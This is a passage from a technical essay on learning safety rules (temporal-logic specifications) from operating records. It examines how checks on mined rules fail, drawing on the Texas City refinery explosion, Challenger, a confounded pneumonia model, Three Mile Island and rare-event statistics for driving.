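In CHURPS, an older design that Bain and Sammut describe, the expert gives rough numbers instead of rules, rating from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each goal. An algorithm then works out which control to use for every combination of small and large deviations, including cases where a control has failed. A learning program condenses the results into a decision tree. The method has run a simulated steel rolling mill. It can cover failures that appear in no log, if the expert's ratings still hold when the equipment is broken.

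For a safety specification, the natural division is for experts to supply the form of the rule and for data to supply the numbers. Take a monitor for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and adjusts an insulin pump. Insulin lowers glucose, and too much of it can be fatal. A doctor could state the form of one rule: don't increase the insulin when glucose is already low and falling. With $g$ for glucose, $\dot g$ for its rate of change and $u$ for "the pump increases the insulin", the rule is

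$$G_{[0,T]}\big(g < \theta \wedge \dot g < 0 \rightarrow \neg u\big).$$

The threshold $\theta$ may differ between patients, so it makes sense to fit it to each patient's data. Routine records aren't enough because, as with the tank, the tightest fit to safe runs may only reflect normal operation. A simulator can supply the missing failures. Suppose extra insulin does no harm in simulated runs that start at 95 mg/dL or above, but causes dangerously low glucose in runs that start at 90. The threshold then lies above 90 and no higher than 95.

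The doctor's template prevents the program from learning an irrelevant regularity, such as the patient's habit of eating at noon. But if the danger also depends on recent exercise, no single value of $\theta$ will be right, and someone has to notice that the rule is missing a condition.

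## How mined rules are checked, and how the checks fail

An engineer can check a mined rule by testing it on records that were not used to mine it, asking experts to review it, comparing it with the written procedure or trying it in a simulator. The tower startups at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion of 23 March 2005 show how a dangerous rule could survive most of these checks. Nobody mined a rule from them at the time, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives enough detail to work out what rule a mining program would have found.

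### A tower filled past its gauge

The tower was 170 feet tall and separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so a reading of 100 percent meant about nine feet of liquid. The written procedure told operators to fill the tower to a reading of 50 percent, or 6.5 feet.

The night crew filled it until the gauge read 99 percent. Investigators later calculated that the liquid was then 13 feet deep. When the day shift resumed the startup, the control-room operator saw a reading of 97 percent and thought it was normal. He couldn't recall a startup with the level as low as 50 percent. He kept the outlet valve shut, partly because of a misunderstanding about where the product should go. Liquid flowed in for about three hours while almost none left.

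| Time | Gauge reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 158 feet |

The gauge's data sheet was out of date, so technicians had probably calibrated it for the wrong liquid density. A separate high-level alarm also failed. At 1:14 p.m. the tower overflowed. Liquid passed through the relief valves and out of a stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

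### Testing the habit on held-out startups

The refinery's computers held records of 19 startups over five years, including the one that ended in the explosion. Most departed from the written procedure. The level rose beyond the gauge's range in 15 of the 19, and therefore in at least 14 of the 18 earlier ones. With $g$ for the gauge reading in percent, a program looking for the usual practice could have returned

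$$F_{[0,T]}(g \geq 99),$$

which means that the reading reaches at least 99 at some point during the startup.

Suppose an engineer had mined this rule from 12 of the 18 earlier startups and held back the other six as a test. On average, at least $6 \times 14/18 \approx 4.7$ of those six would have fit the rule, and the accident startup fits it too.

A limit rule would have done even better. The tightest fit to the template $G_{[0,T]}(g \leq \theta)$ is a $\theta$ of about 100, and every startup satisfies that rule because the gauge can't show a higher number. The control-room operator told investigators he had believed something very similar, that the tower was safe as long as the level stayed within the gauge's range. The reading stayed within that range throughout the accident, while the liquid rose to the top of the tower. A useful limit would have had to apply to the actual level, which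 the plant did not record.

The accident startup would probably also have met a heating limit mined from earlier startups. The procedure allowed the liquid returning from the heater to warm by at most 50°F an hour, but in most of the earlier startups it warmed at over 100°F an hour, and in six at over 150°F. On the day of the accident it averaged 73°F an hour over three hours. The investigators may have measured the earlier rates over shorter periods, so the comparison may not be exact.

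The crews had a good reason for filling the tower so high. The level often swung sharply during startup, and if it fell too far, liquid would stop flowing to the furnace. That could overheat and damage the furnace tubes, or trigger an automatic shutdown and end the startup. The alarm records fit this explanation, since over the 19 startups the level spent more than 50 hours above the high alarm point and only about five hours below the low one.

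A program that infers limits from what operators avoid might well have inferred a minimum level. It would not have inferred a maximum, because the crews didn't avoid high levels. Interviews would probably have missed the danger of a high level too. The operators could explain the risk to the furnace from a low level, but their training had not covered the hazards of overfilling, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that they were unaware of them. Eighteen startups without an explosion were also too few to show that running at a high level was safe.

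### How departures become normal

At Texas City, none of the 18 earlier startups led to an investigation, although pressure had probably opened the relief valves in two of them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a rule because nothing bad has followed. She used it to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite known problems with its booster rockets.

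On some shuttle flights, hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers looked for the cause each time and made repairs. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Reviewers compared the latest damage with the damage accepted at the previous review, rather than with the original standard. When engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, and all seven people on board died.

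A program that keeps refitting a tight limit to new records would do the same thing automatically. If $x_n$ is the highest level in the latest batch of records, the new limit is

$$\theta_n = \max(\theta_{n-1},\, x_n).$$

The limit can rise but never fall. Suppose the limit for the invented tank starts at 62 percent, and the plant investigates only when a crew exceeds the current limit by more than 3 points. If the highest level rises by 3 points every month, the limit reaches 80 percent after six months without an investigation. To prevent this, engineers have to compare each new limit with a fixed standard that does not come from the records.

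Vaughan's account fits Texas City only in part. The investigators' totals for the five years don't show whether the crews filled the tower higher over time. The crews were also working around a procedure that didn't address the swings in level. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes such departures with the psychologist James Reason's term "necessary violations", meaning that people can't get the job done without them.

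### The asthma rule

A pattern that holds in thousands of cases can still be dangerous to act on. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

The pattern was real, but asthma did not protect anyone. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. This is confounding, where a third factor, here the extra care, produces a misleading link between two others.

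In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 asthma patients go to intensive care, where 5 percent die, and the other 100 receive ordinary care, where 30 percent die. In total, 75 patients die, or 7.5 percent, which is lower than the death rate of about 11 percent among all patients in the real data. If a hospital concluded that asthma patients were at low risk and gave all 1,000 ordinary care, about 300 would die.

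Held-out data can't reveal the mistake, because the held-out patients received the same extra care. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It predicted deaths more accurately than the methods they compared it with, but it too had learned that asthma lowers the risk. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

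Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the original pneumonia model as correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The same is true of a rule mined from operators.

The same confounding could occur in a plant. If a valve tends to stick, operators may check it every ten minutes, and its tank may overflow less often than the others. A program could learn that sticking valves are safe. An automated system that relied on this rule and dropped the checks would remove what had kept the tank safe.

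### What expert reviewers catch

Doctors caught the asthma error when the team showed them the rule at a project meeting, Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They said the pattern was probably real, because they regarded asthma as a serious risk and treated these patients aggressively. They also said that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

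This review worked because doctors could read the program's rule and because the rule contradicted what they knew. The most accurate programs in the original project were neural networks, which nobody could read this way. The team decided not to use them on patients because they might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. In the newer model, each factor has its own graph, so an expert can delete or redraw the asthma effect.

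An operator at Texas City would have had no such reason to object to a rule about filling the tower high, because the rule agreed with experience and had a sensible explanation. Specialists from outside the crew might have objected, but specialists reviewed this unit in three hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs), and none of the studies identified that the tower could overfill and send liquid into the drum and stack. BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, carried out the studies in 1993, 1998 and 2003. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a pressure rose too high.

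A separate safety review considered overfilling but dismissed it as not credible because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. But the refinery had not put them on its list of critical instruments, and the investigators found no record of maintenance on the gauge in the previous five years.

No documented accident appears to have followed from experts approving a mined rule, perhaps because few plants have used one.

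### Can reviewers read the formulas?

Researchers often justify mining STL formulas by arguing that people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers that made similar claims about temporal logic and found that none had tested those claims on people.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, with an STL rule for one team's movements. They had to say whether every plan that followed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow it. The rules appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees.

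On average, participants were right 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The format made no significant difference, although people preferred the English text. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident, and equally so when they were wrong.

Participants were usually right when a rule guaranteed a win but usually wrong when it allowed a loss, an asymmetry that matters for safety. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to rule out every losing one.

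The first section's formula for returning the tank to 70 percent within 15 minutes shows how easily this can happen. A reviewer who pictures the level rising to 75 and falling back will probably approve it. But the formula also allows the tank to overflow, as long as the level returns to 70 within 15 minutes. A safe specification would need a separate upper limit.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Its 55 participants played a similar game with only two possible answers. Two of the groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a rule before approving it, or one losing route that obeyed the rule before rejecting it. Software told one of these two groups whether their routes obeyed the rule.

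| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The exercise roughly doubled the time people spent without clearly improving their answers, since the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing between two answers would give 50 percent, and the overall average was 65 percent, higher than in the earlier experiment. In the group without feedback, a third of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to obey.

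When a rule was unsafe, participants were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it if they answered wrongly than if they answered correctly. Drawing three winning routes may have reassured them that no losing route existed, much as uneventful startups reassured people at the refinery. One participant took a more useful approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

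Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do this for reviewers by showing them runs that only just satisfy a formula. Some tools already generate examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which displays behaviour that a formula allows so that the person who wrote it can spot anything unintended. The researchers found it useful for their own formulas, but they have backgrounds in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that does not require the teacher to read formulas, only to label example runs and answer questions in plain language. Its developers have not yet tested it with human users.

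Both experiments used an abstract game and included many beginners. An engineer who knows a plant well might notice a missing upper limit that a stranger would overlook, but neither experiment tested this.

### Agreement with the written procedure

At Texas City, the procedure called for filling the tower to a reading of 50 percent, but crews filled it to 99 percent. Comparing the mined rule with the procedure would have exposed this conflict immediately. However, a conflict does not show whether the rule or the procedure is wrong, and the same is true when airline crews continue unstable approaches to landing.

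BP's own investigation argued that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. But the crews had reasons to distrust them. The startup procedure did not cover a startup that stopped overnight and resumed with another crew, and it did not explain the danger of keeping the outlet shut. Managers certified it as up to date every year, yet they let operators mark steps as "not applicable" without any risk analysis. An engineer who saw how often crews departed from the procedure could easily have concluded that the procedure needed correcting, rather than the crews' behavior.

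A mined rule can also be wrong even when it agrees with a document. The unit's list of safe operating limits gave a maximum pressure of 70 pounds per square inch for the tower. The refinery had since lowered the permitted pressure to 40 because of corrosion, but nobody had updated the list. During the accident the pressure peaked at 63. A mined rule of "pressure stays below 70" would have matched the document and held throughout the accident.

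The list had no upper limit for the liquid level. BP had software for recording when a unit went outside its limits, but without that upper limit the software could not record the overfilled startups. The refinery had also never switched on the function that reported such events to managers.

### Trials in a simulator

The control-room operators had no simulator of their unit. An internal review in 2001 had called for a simulator or an effective programme of emergency drills. BP's training department also pressed for simulators, but managers objected to the cost. After the accident, the head of the department wrote that it would cost the refinery enough to have bought several simulators for every unit.

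An ordinary simulator might still have missed the overflow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that standard distillation programs could not accurately model the tower that day, because it was full of liquid and no distillation was taking place. The investigators had to combine several methods:

1. They added up the liquid that had entered and left. This put the level at 143 feet just before the overflow, which would have left more than 20 feet of empty space.
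2. They allowed for the expansion of the liquid as it warmed, which raised the level to 161 feet.
3. They examined how vapour bubbles built up lower in the tower and concluded that these had pushed the remaining liquid over the top. Less than 0.1 percent of the liquid had to turn to vapour for this to happen.

A simulator that tracked only the amount of liquid would have shown that the tower was dangerously full, but not that it was about to overflow. If an engineer had used it to test a limit of 150 feet, the accident run would have passed.

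### Checks that would have caught the errors

| Check | Error it could have exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | The tower was filling while the gauge reading fell | Working flow meters and training |
| Gauge with a wider range | The level was above the first gauge's span | Equipment and maintenance |
| Hazard analysis | The level had no upper limit | Several specialists' time |
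| Accident reports from similar equipment | Crews guarded only against a low level | Reading time |
| Search for counterexamples | The rule could hold during a disaster | A model that includes faulty instruments |
| Record of extra precautions | Care made a dangerous condition look safe | More detailed data |

A **material balance** compares what enters a vessel with what leaves it. With $V$ for the volume of liquid in the tower and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ for the flows in and out, the calculation and the rule are

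$$V(t) = V(0) + \int_0^t \big(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}\big)\,d\tau, \qquad G_{[0,T]}\big(V < V_{\max}\big).$$

The limit $V_{\max}$ comes from the size of the tower, with room for expansion and vapour, not from the crews' usual practice. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving from the bottom, though almost nothing was actually leaving there. Even by these readings, about 80 percent of the liquid was either collecting in the tower or leaving from the top. The level rose by about three quarters of a foot a minute on average, fast enough to fill the gauge's span in seven minutes.

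This check needs little more than subtraction, but the operators' training did not explain it, and the control system showed the two flows on different screens.

A second gauge that reached higher would have shown the level directly, if it had worked. At Texas City the existing gauge, the backup alarm and the sight glass had all failed. The distillation expert Henry Kister advises against starting a tower without a reliable level reading. Following that advice can mean a delay. BP's supervisors knew the gauge needed repair but postponed the repair until after the startup because the schedule was tight.

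The three HAZOPs show that a hazard analysis is limited by the questions the team asks. A team reviewing a mined rule should ask what would happen if the rule held but the instrument it relies on gave a wrong reading. It should also read accident reports. In 1994 another tower in the same unit overfilled while its gauge stayed at 91 percent, and operators struggled with it for 24 hours. That year, workers at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while its outlet was shut, which led to an explosion. The British safety regulator had published the lessons by 1997. Reading these reports would have taken a few hours, but the 1998 HAZOP at Texas City did not address even the refinery's own 1994 incidents.

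A **search for counterexamples** looks for a run that obeys the rule and still ends in harm. For the rule that the gauge reading never exceeds 100, the accident is such a run. Software can find it only if its model treats the reading and the true level as separate quantities. If the model assumes the gauge is always right, the search will find nothing and the rule will appear safe. Engineers must therefore decide which instruments might fail and how, and each fault they add makes the search larger.

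Confounding is harder to test for, because the direct test is to remove the extra care and see what happens. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' treatment for this purpose is usually unethical. A plant can remove a precaution in a simulator, but only if someone knows the precaution exists. If operators check a sticking valve by eye, the log may not show the check, so an engineer would have to record such precautions by watching the crew or asking them.

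Engineers also have to decide what to do with a rule that passes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites an industry ranking in which operating procedures are the least reliable safeguard, because they depend on people acting correctly under stress or fatigue. The control-room operator at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Automatic equipment that shuts off the feed when the level gets too high ranks above procedures, but a correct limit is only useful to it if the sensor can measure that high.

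## What routine data says about rare events

The Texas City refinery's records show 18 startups of the tower without an explosion before the startup in which an explosion killed 15 people. A series of safe startups puts an upper bound on the probability of disaster at the next one, but after only 18 that bound is still high.

### What a record without failures proves

Suppose every run of a task has the same unknown chance $p$ of ending in disaster, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run of luck would happen only 5 percent of the time:

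$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because none of their patients has been harmed.

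After 18 good startups, the exact upper bound on the chance of a disaster per startup was 15.3 percent, and a nineteenth would have lowered it only to 14.6. The record was compatible with a disaster in about one startup in seven. The evidence for the safety of filling the tower beyond the gauge's range was even weaker. If crews had done this in 14 of the 18 startups, the bound for that practice was 19 percent.

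The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. If a gauge slowly drifts out of calibration, each startup is more dangerous than the last, and past successes become weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

Treating the bound as an estimate of the risk can lead to bad decisions. A procedure that crews have carried out three times without failure has a bound of 63 percent, while one carried out 300 times without failure has a bound of 1 percent. A manager who ranked hazards by these bounds would spend the safety budget on the procedures the plant carries out least often. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining the record with other knowledge about the hazard. At Texas City, that knowledge could have included the earlier overfilling in the same unit.

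Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that they were at least as safe, driverless cars would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

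Waymo has now almost covered the shorter distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance, so even zero deaths would be only borderline evidence of an improvement. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

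More frequent events are much easier to measure. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers after only about 50 million miles.

### Why more data may not help a learning program

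A program may learn little from the records even if they include some emergencies. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains why for neural networks. A network learns in small steps, each time adjusting its settings based on an average over a batch of examples. In the paper's model, ordinary driving pushes the settings in random directions that cancel out on average, and only the rare dangerous moments push them towards safer driving.

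Let $\rho$ be the share of dangerous moments in the data. Liu and Feng compare the variance, a measure of noise, when the average includes every example and when it counts only the dangerous ones:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{all}} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{Var}_{\text{dangerous}}.$$

If one moment in a million is dangerous, learning from every moment is at least a million times noisier than learning from the dangerous ones alone. The proof assumes that dangerous moments do not produce larger training updates than ordinary ones, which Liu and Feng consider reasonable early in training.

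Discarding the ordinary moments reduces the noise but does not create more examples. A batch of a million moments would still contain one dangerous moment on average, and 37 percent of such batches would contain none. Someone also has to decide which moments count as dangerous. Liu and Feng argue that the network needs to learn from near misses as well as crashes.

Specification mining has a similar problem. In a record with one emergency per million entries, a formula that is wrong in every emergency still fits 99.9999 percent of the entries.

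### A sound rule that failed at Three Mile Island

Records of ten thousand uneventful shifts indicate that the chance of an emergency is at most about 0.03 percent per shift, but they don't show how operators should handle one, because they contain no examples. They also leave out any hazard that operators were never tempted to approach.

Operators may then apply a rule from normal running to an emergency in which it is wrong. This happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The plant's pressuriser was a tank of water with a cushion of steam at the top, which kept the reactor's cooling water under steady pressure. If the tank filled completely, the cushion would disappear and a small change in temperature could make the pressure jump. Operators had therefore learned never to let it fill. With $p$ for the level in percent, the rule was

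$$G_{[0,T]}(p < 100).$$

A log-mining program would have found strong support for this rule in the records of normal operation, and an interviewer would have heard a good reason for it.

The accident went as follows:

1. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to release pressure and then stuck open.
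2. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. In fact, it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
3. Cooling water escaped, the pressure fell, and emergency pumps automatically began to inject more water.
4. As the pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled. Steam elsewhere in the system helped to push water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the reactor was losing coolant.
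5. The operators saw the level rising and cut back the emergency injection to keep the pressuriser from filling.

The water eventually fell below the top of the core, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

In normal running, the pressuriser level was a good guide to how much water the system held. The leak at the top broke that connection. A rule for the emergency has to refer to the condition of the coolant instead. With $e$ for "emergency injection has started", $b$ for "the coolant is safely below boiling" and $i$ for "injection continues at full flow", it could be

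$$G_{[0,T]}\big(e \wedge \neg b \rightarrow i\big).$$

A program could not have learned this rule from normal operation, because the condition on the left was never true. Every uneventful shift therefore satisfies both the formula and its opposite, that the operators must cut the injection.

### Near misses, recoveries and margins

An event at another plant had already shown the danger. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also reduced the injection when the pressuriser level rose. Their reactor was running at only about 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes they found the leak and closed a backup valve. An engineer at the manufacturer recommended new instructions for operators, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

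Near misses like this one are the best argument for learning about disasters from operating records. Even if a single plant's records contain no emergencies, the records of its whole industry contain several that almost became disasters.

Some countries systematically collect reports of such events. In *Near Miss Archive*, Ansaldi, Agnello and colleagues describe about 4,000 reports that inspectors gathered over five years from Italian sites that handle dangerous substances. The reports describe what failed and what stopped the event from getting worse, information that routine logs lack. Coverage is uneven because some sites report only releases of dangerous substances, while others include any unsafe condition. A high number of reports from a site may just mean that its staff report events more honestly than staff elsewhere.

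Small recoveries are far more common than near misses, but recordings show only part of them. In *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*, Holbrook (2024) analyzes 100 statements that one crew made after the simulated storm flight about their thinking. A third described thinking that an observer could not easily have seen, and a fifth described helpful actions that formal training did not directly cover. One first officer rested an arm on the thrust levers to feel whether they moved, a habit that a flight recorder would not capture even though it would store the levers' movement.

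The margins that operators keep can also reveal a danger that has never materialised. The operator in the tank interview, for example, ordered the valve shut earlier when the tank was filling faster, so that the level would always peak at 95 percent. A program could infer that limit from a log of many such orders at various filling speeds, even if the log contained no overflows. An operator who stopped at a convenient level out of habit would not adjust for the speed in this way.

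This works only for dangers that operators understand. The crew at Three Mile Island carefully kept the pressuriser from getting close to full, and the crews at Texas City kept the tower from getting close to empty.

### From near-crashes to crashes

Road safety researchers use near-crashes, which are more common than crashes, to estimate how often crashes happen. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) analyses 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of about 3,400 Americans. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports only hundreds of crashes in the same study. The counts may differ because one includes trivial contacts, such as a tyre hitting the kerb.

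Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of data. It estimates the chance of a crash from the pattern of close calls:

1. For each encounter between two vehicles, find the shortest time to collision.
2. Choose a threshold $u$, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters that came closer than that.
3. Fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far each encounter fell below the threshold. The curve has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, which together determine how quickly closer calls become rarer.
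4. Extend the curve to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash.

The chance that an encounter past the threshold ends in a crash is then

$$R = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

In an invented example with $u = 1.5$, $\sigma = 0.4$ and $\xi = -0.2$, $R$ is $0.25^5$, or about 1 in 1,000. A junction with 2,000 such encounters a year would have about two crashes a year. If $\xi$ is −0.25 instead, $R$ falls to about 1 in 66,000, and the junction would have about one crash every 33 years. At −0.3, the curve ends before it reaches zero, so crashes are impossible under the model. Differences in $\xi$ this small are hard to detect among the close calls, but they can change the forecast from two crashes a year to none.

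Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash forecasts based on close calls with police records at five junctions in Leeds, England. The close calls came from a simulator whose drivers had learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They simulated one hour of morning traffic five times at each junction. The forecasts fell within the 95 percent range of the police figures at all five junctions when they fitted a curve to each hour and averaged the results, but at only three when they combined the five hours before fitting.

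At the junction with the most crashes, police recorded 2.67 a year, and the two forecasts were 4.25 and 2.11. But police recorded only one to eight crashes per junction in three years, so the ranges were wide. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have been right for all five. The published formula has no term for the number of close calls, so a junction with ten times as many close calls would get the same forecast if the curve had the same shape.

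The researchers tried counting the learned drivers' simulated crashes directly. This gave annual rates of zero at three junctions, 1,752 at the fourth and 47,304 at the fifth. The 1,752 came from a single crash in five simulated hours. By the rule of three, even five hours without a crash is compatible with about 5,000 crashes a year, so the zeros are almost uninformative. The 47,304 is more informative because it came from 27 crashes in five hours, at the junction where police recorded fewer than three a year. The researchers suggest that the simulated drivers had learned how people get into and out of close calls but had seen too few crashes to learn how people fail.

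Forecasts from real close calls are also hard to check. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies the method to sensor data from Waymo's cars. The researchers had no crashes in the study area to compare with, so they tested the model on near misses they had held back. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses, which the crash forecast depends on most, and too few of the milder ones.

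Even an accurate forecast gives only the frequency of crashes, so a driver who knows that a junction will have two a year still does not know how to avoid one. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that several recent studies of this kind estimate crash risk rather than produce a constraint for a controller.

### Whether minor and major events share causes

All of these methods assume that a near miss is a disaster that stopped early. Under the Italian standard that Ansaldi and colleagues quote, a major near miss has the same causes as a major accident and differs only in how far the consequences developed or in who happened to be there. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island fit this description closely, because the same fault led to the same mistake in both.

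A fall in smaller events does not always mean that a disaster is less likely. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, managers took comfort from a falling rate of personal injuries. Most of those injuries had causes such as trips and falls, and preventing them did nothing to stop a tower from overfilling. A company that counted every minor event as a small version of a disaster would have concluded that the refinery was becoming safer.

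Driving data support a middle position: near-crashes are good evidence of how danger arises but poor evidence of how drivers fail to escape it, because in every near-crash someone reacted in time. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) observes that a rear-end crash and a near-crash can begin with the same braking by the car in front, and that the outcome then depends on how quickly and how hard the following driver brakes. The researchers added to their data only near-crashes that resembled a recorded crash, and adjusted their weights to avoid distorting the overall pattern.

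A near miss is thus most useful if an engineer can trace the path from it to the disaster and identify what prevented the disaster. At Davis-Besse, a disaster would have required higher reactor power and a longer delay in finding the leak. No such path connects a slip on a refinery staircase to an explosion.

### Emergencies in simulators

Nuclear operators regularly practise emergencies in full-size copies of their control rooms, and two databases hold the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed SACADA with the operator of a plant in Texas. After a training session, staff record whether the crew performed each part of the task satisfactorily, what kind of error occurred, and conditions such as workload. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX records both the errors and the opportunities to make them, so analysts can calculate an error rate for each type of task.

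Such databases record many crews facing the same emergency, which plant logs almost never do. The samples are still small. If 60 crews handled a simulated leak without a mistake, the true error rate could still be nearly 5 percent by the rule of three. The instructors also judge crews against existing procedures and training goals, so a crew that broke a bad procedure for a good reason could count as having made an error unless someone asked why.

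Simulator records can't show whether crews behave the same way in a real accident. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and nobody will die if they fail. The accident at Three Mile Island began at four in the morning, during an ordinary night shift. To compare the two settings directly, researchers would need many real emergencies of the same kind, and they use simulators because there are too few.

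A simulator can also leave out the feature that makes an emergency confusing. The Three Mile Island operators had trained on the manufacturer's simulator, which before the accident could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure. Even thousands of training records from it would not have included the situation in which the usual rule was wrong.

Interviews can add the reasons that simulator records lack. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, Salwei and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through four simulated emergencies and explained their decisions afterwards. Interviewing people right after an event reduces the memory problems that affect interviews about old incidents, and the researchers know exactly what happened.

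The team had to standardise the interviews across several sites and train the interviewers to overcome social norms that got in the way of good questioning. An early analysis of 64 transcripts found that decisions varied with the demands of each emergency, as they should, and that anaesthesiologists interpreted and managed the same case differently. A program that mined only their most common response would lose those differences. The interviews show how doctors think in a simulated crisis, but it is still unclear whether they would think the same way with a real patient.

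For automated cars, software can create the emergencies. Zeng and colleagues' scenario generator produced at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that its public data could represent. The software sets the attacking car's dangerous manoeuvre before working out the threatened car's response, so it cannot make the scene easier by moving the attacker out of the way. The response may use information about the attacker only after the attack has begun, so it cannot rely on foresight that a real driver would lack.

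These scenes show what a car could do to escape, which near-crash statistics do not. Because software calculates the response, the scenes do not show what human drivers would do. The pre-crash types come from a US government classification, so the test covers kinds of danger that people have already identified. An unfamiliar emergency, such as the stuck valve and rising water level were for the crew at Three Mile Island, would appear only if someone thought to describe it.
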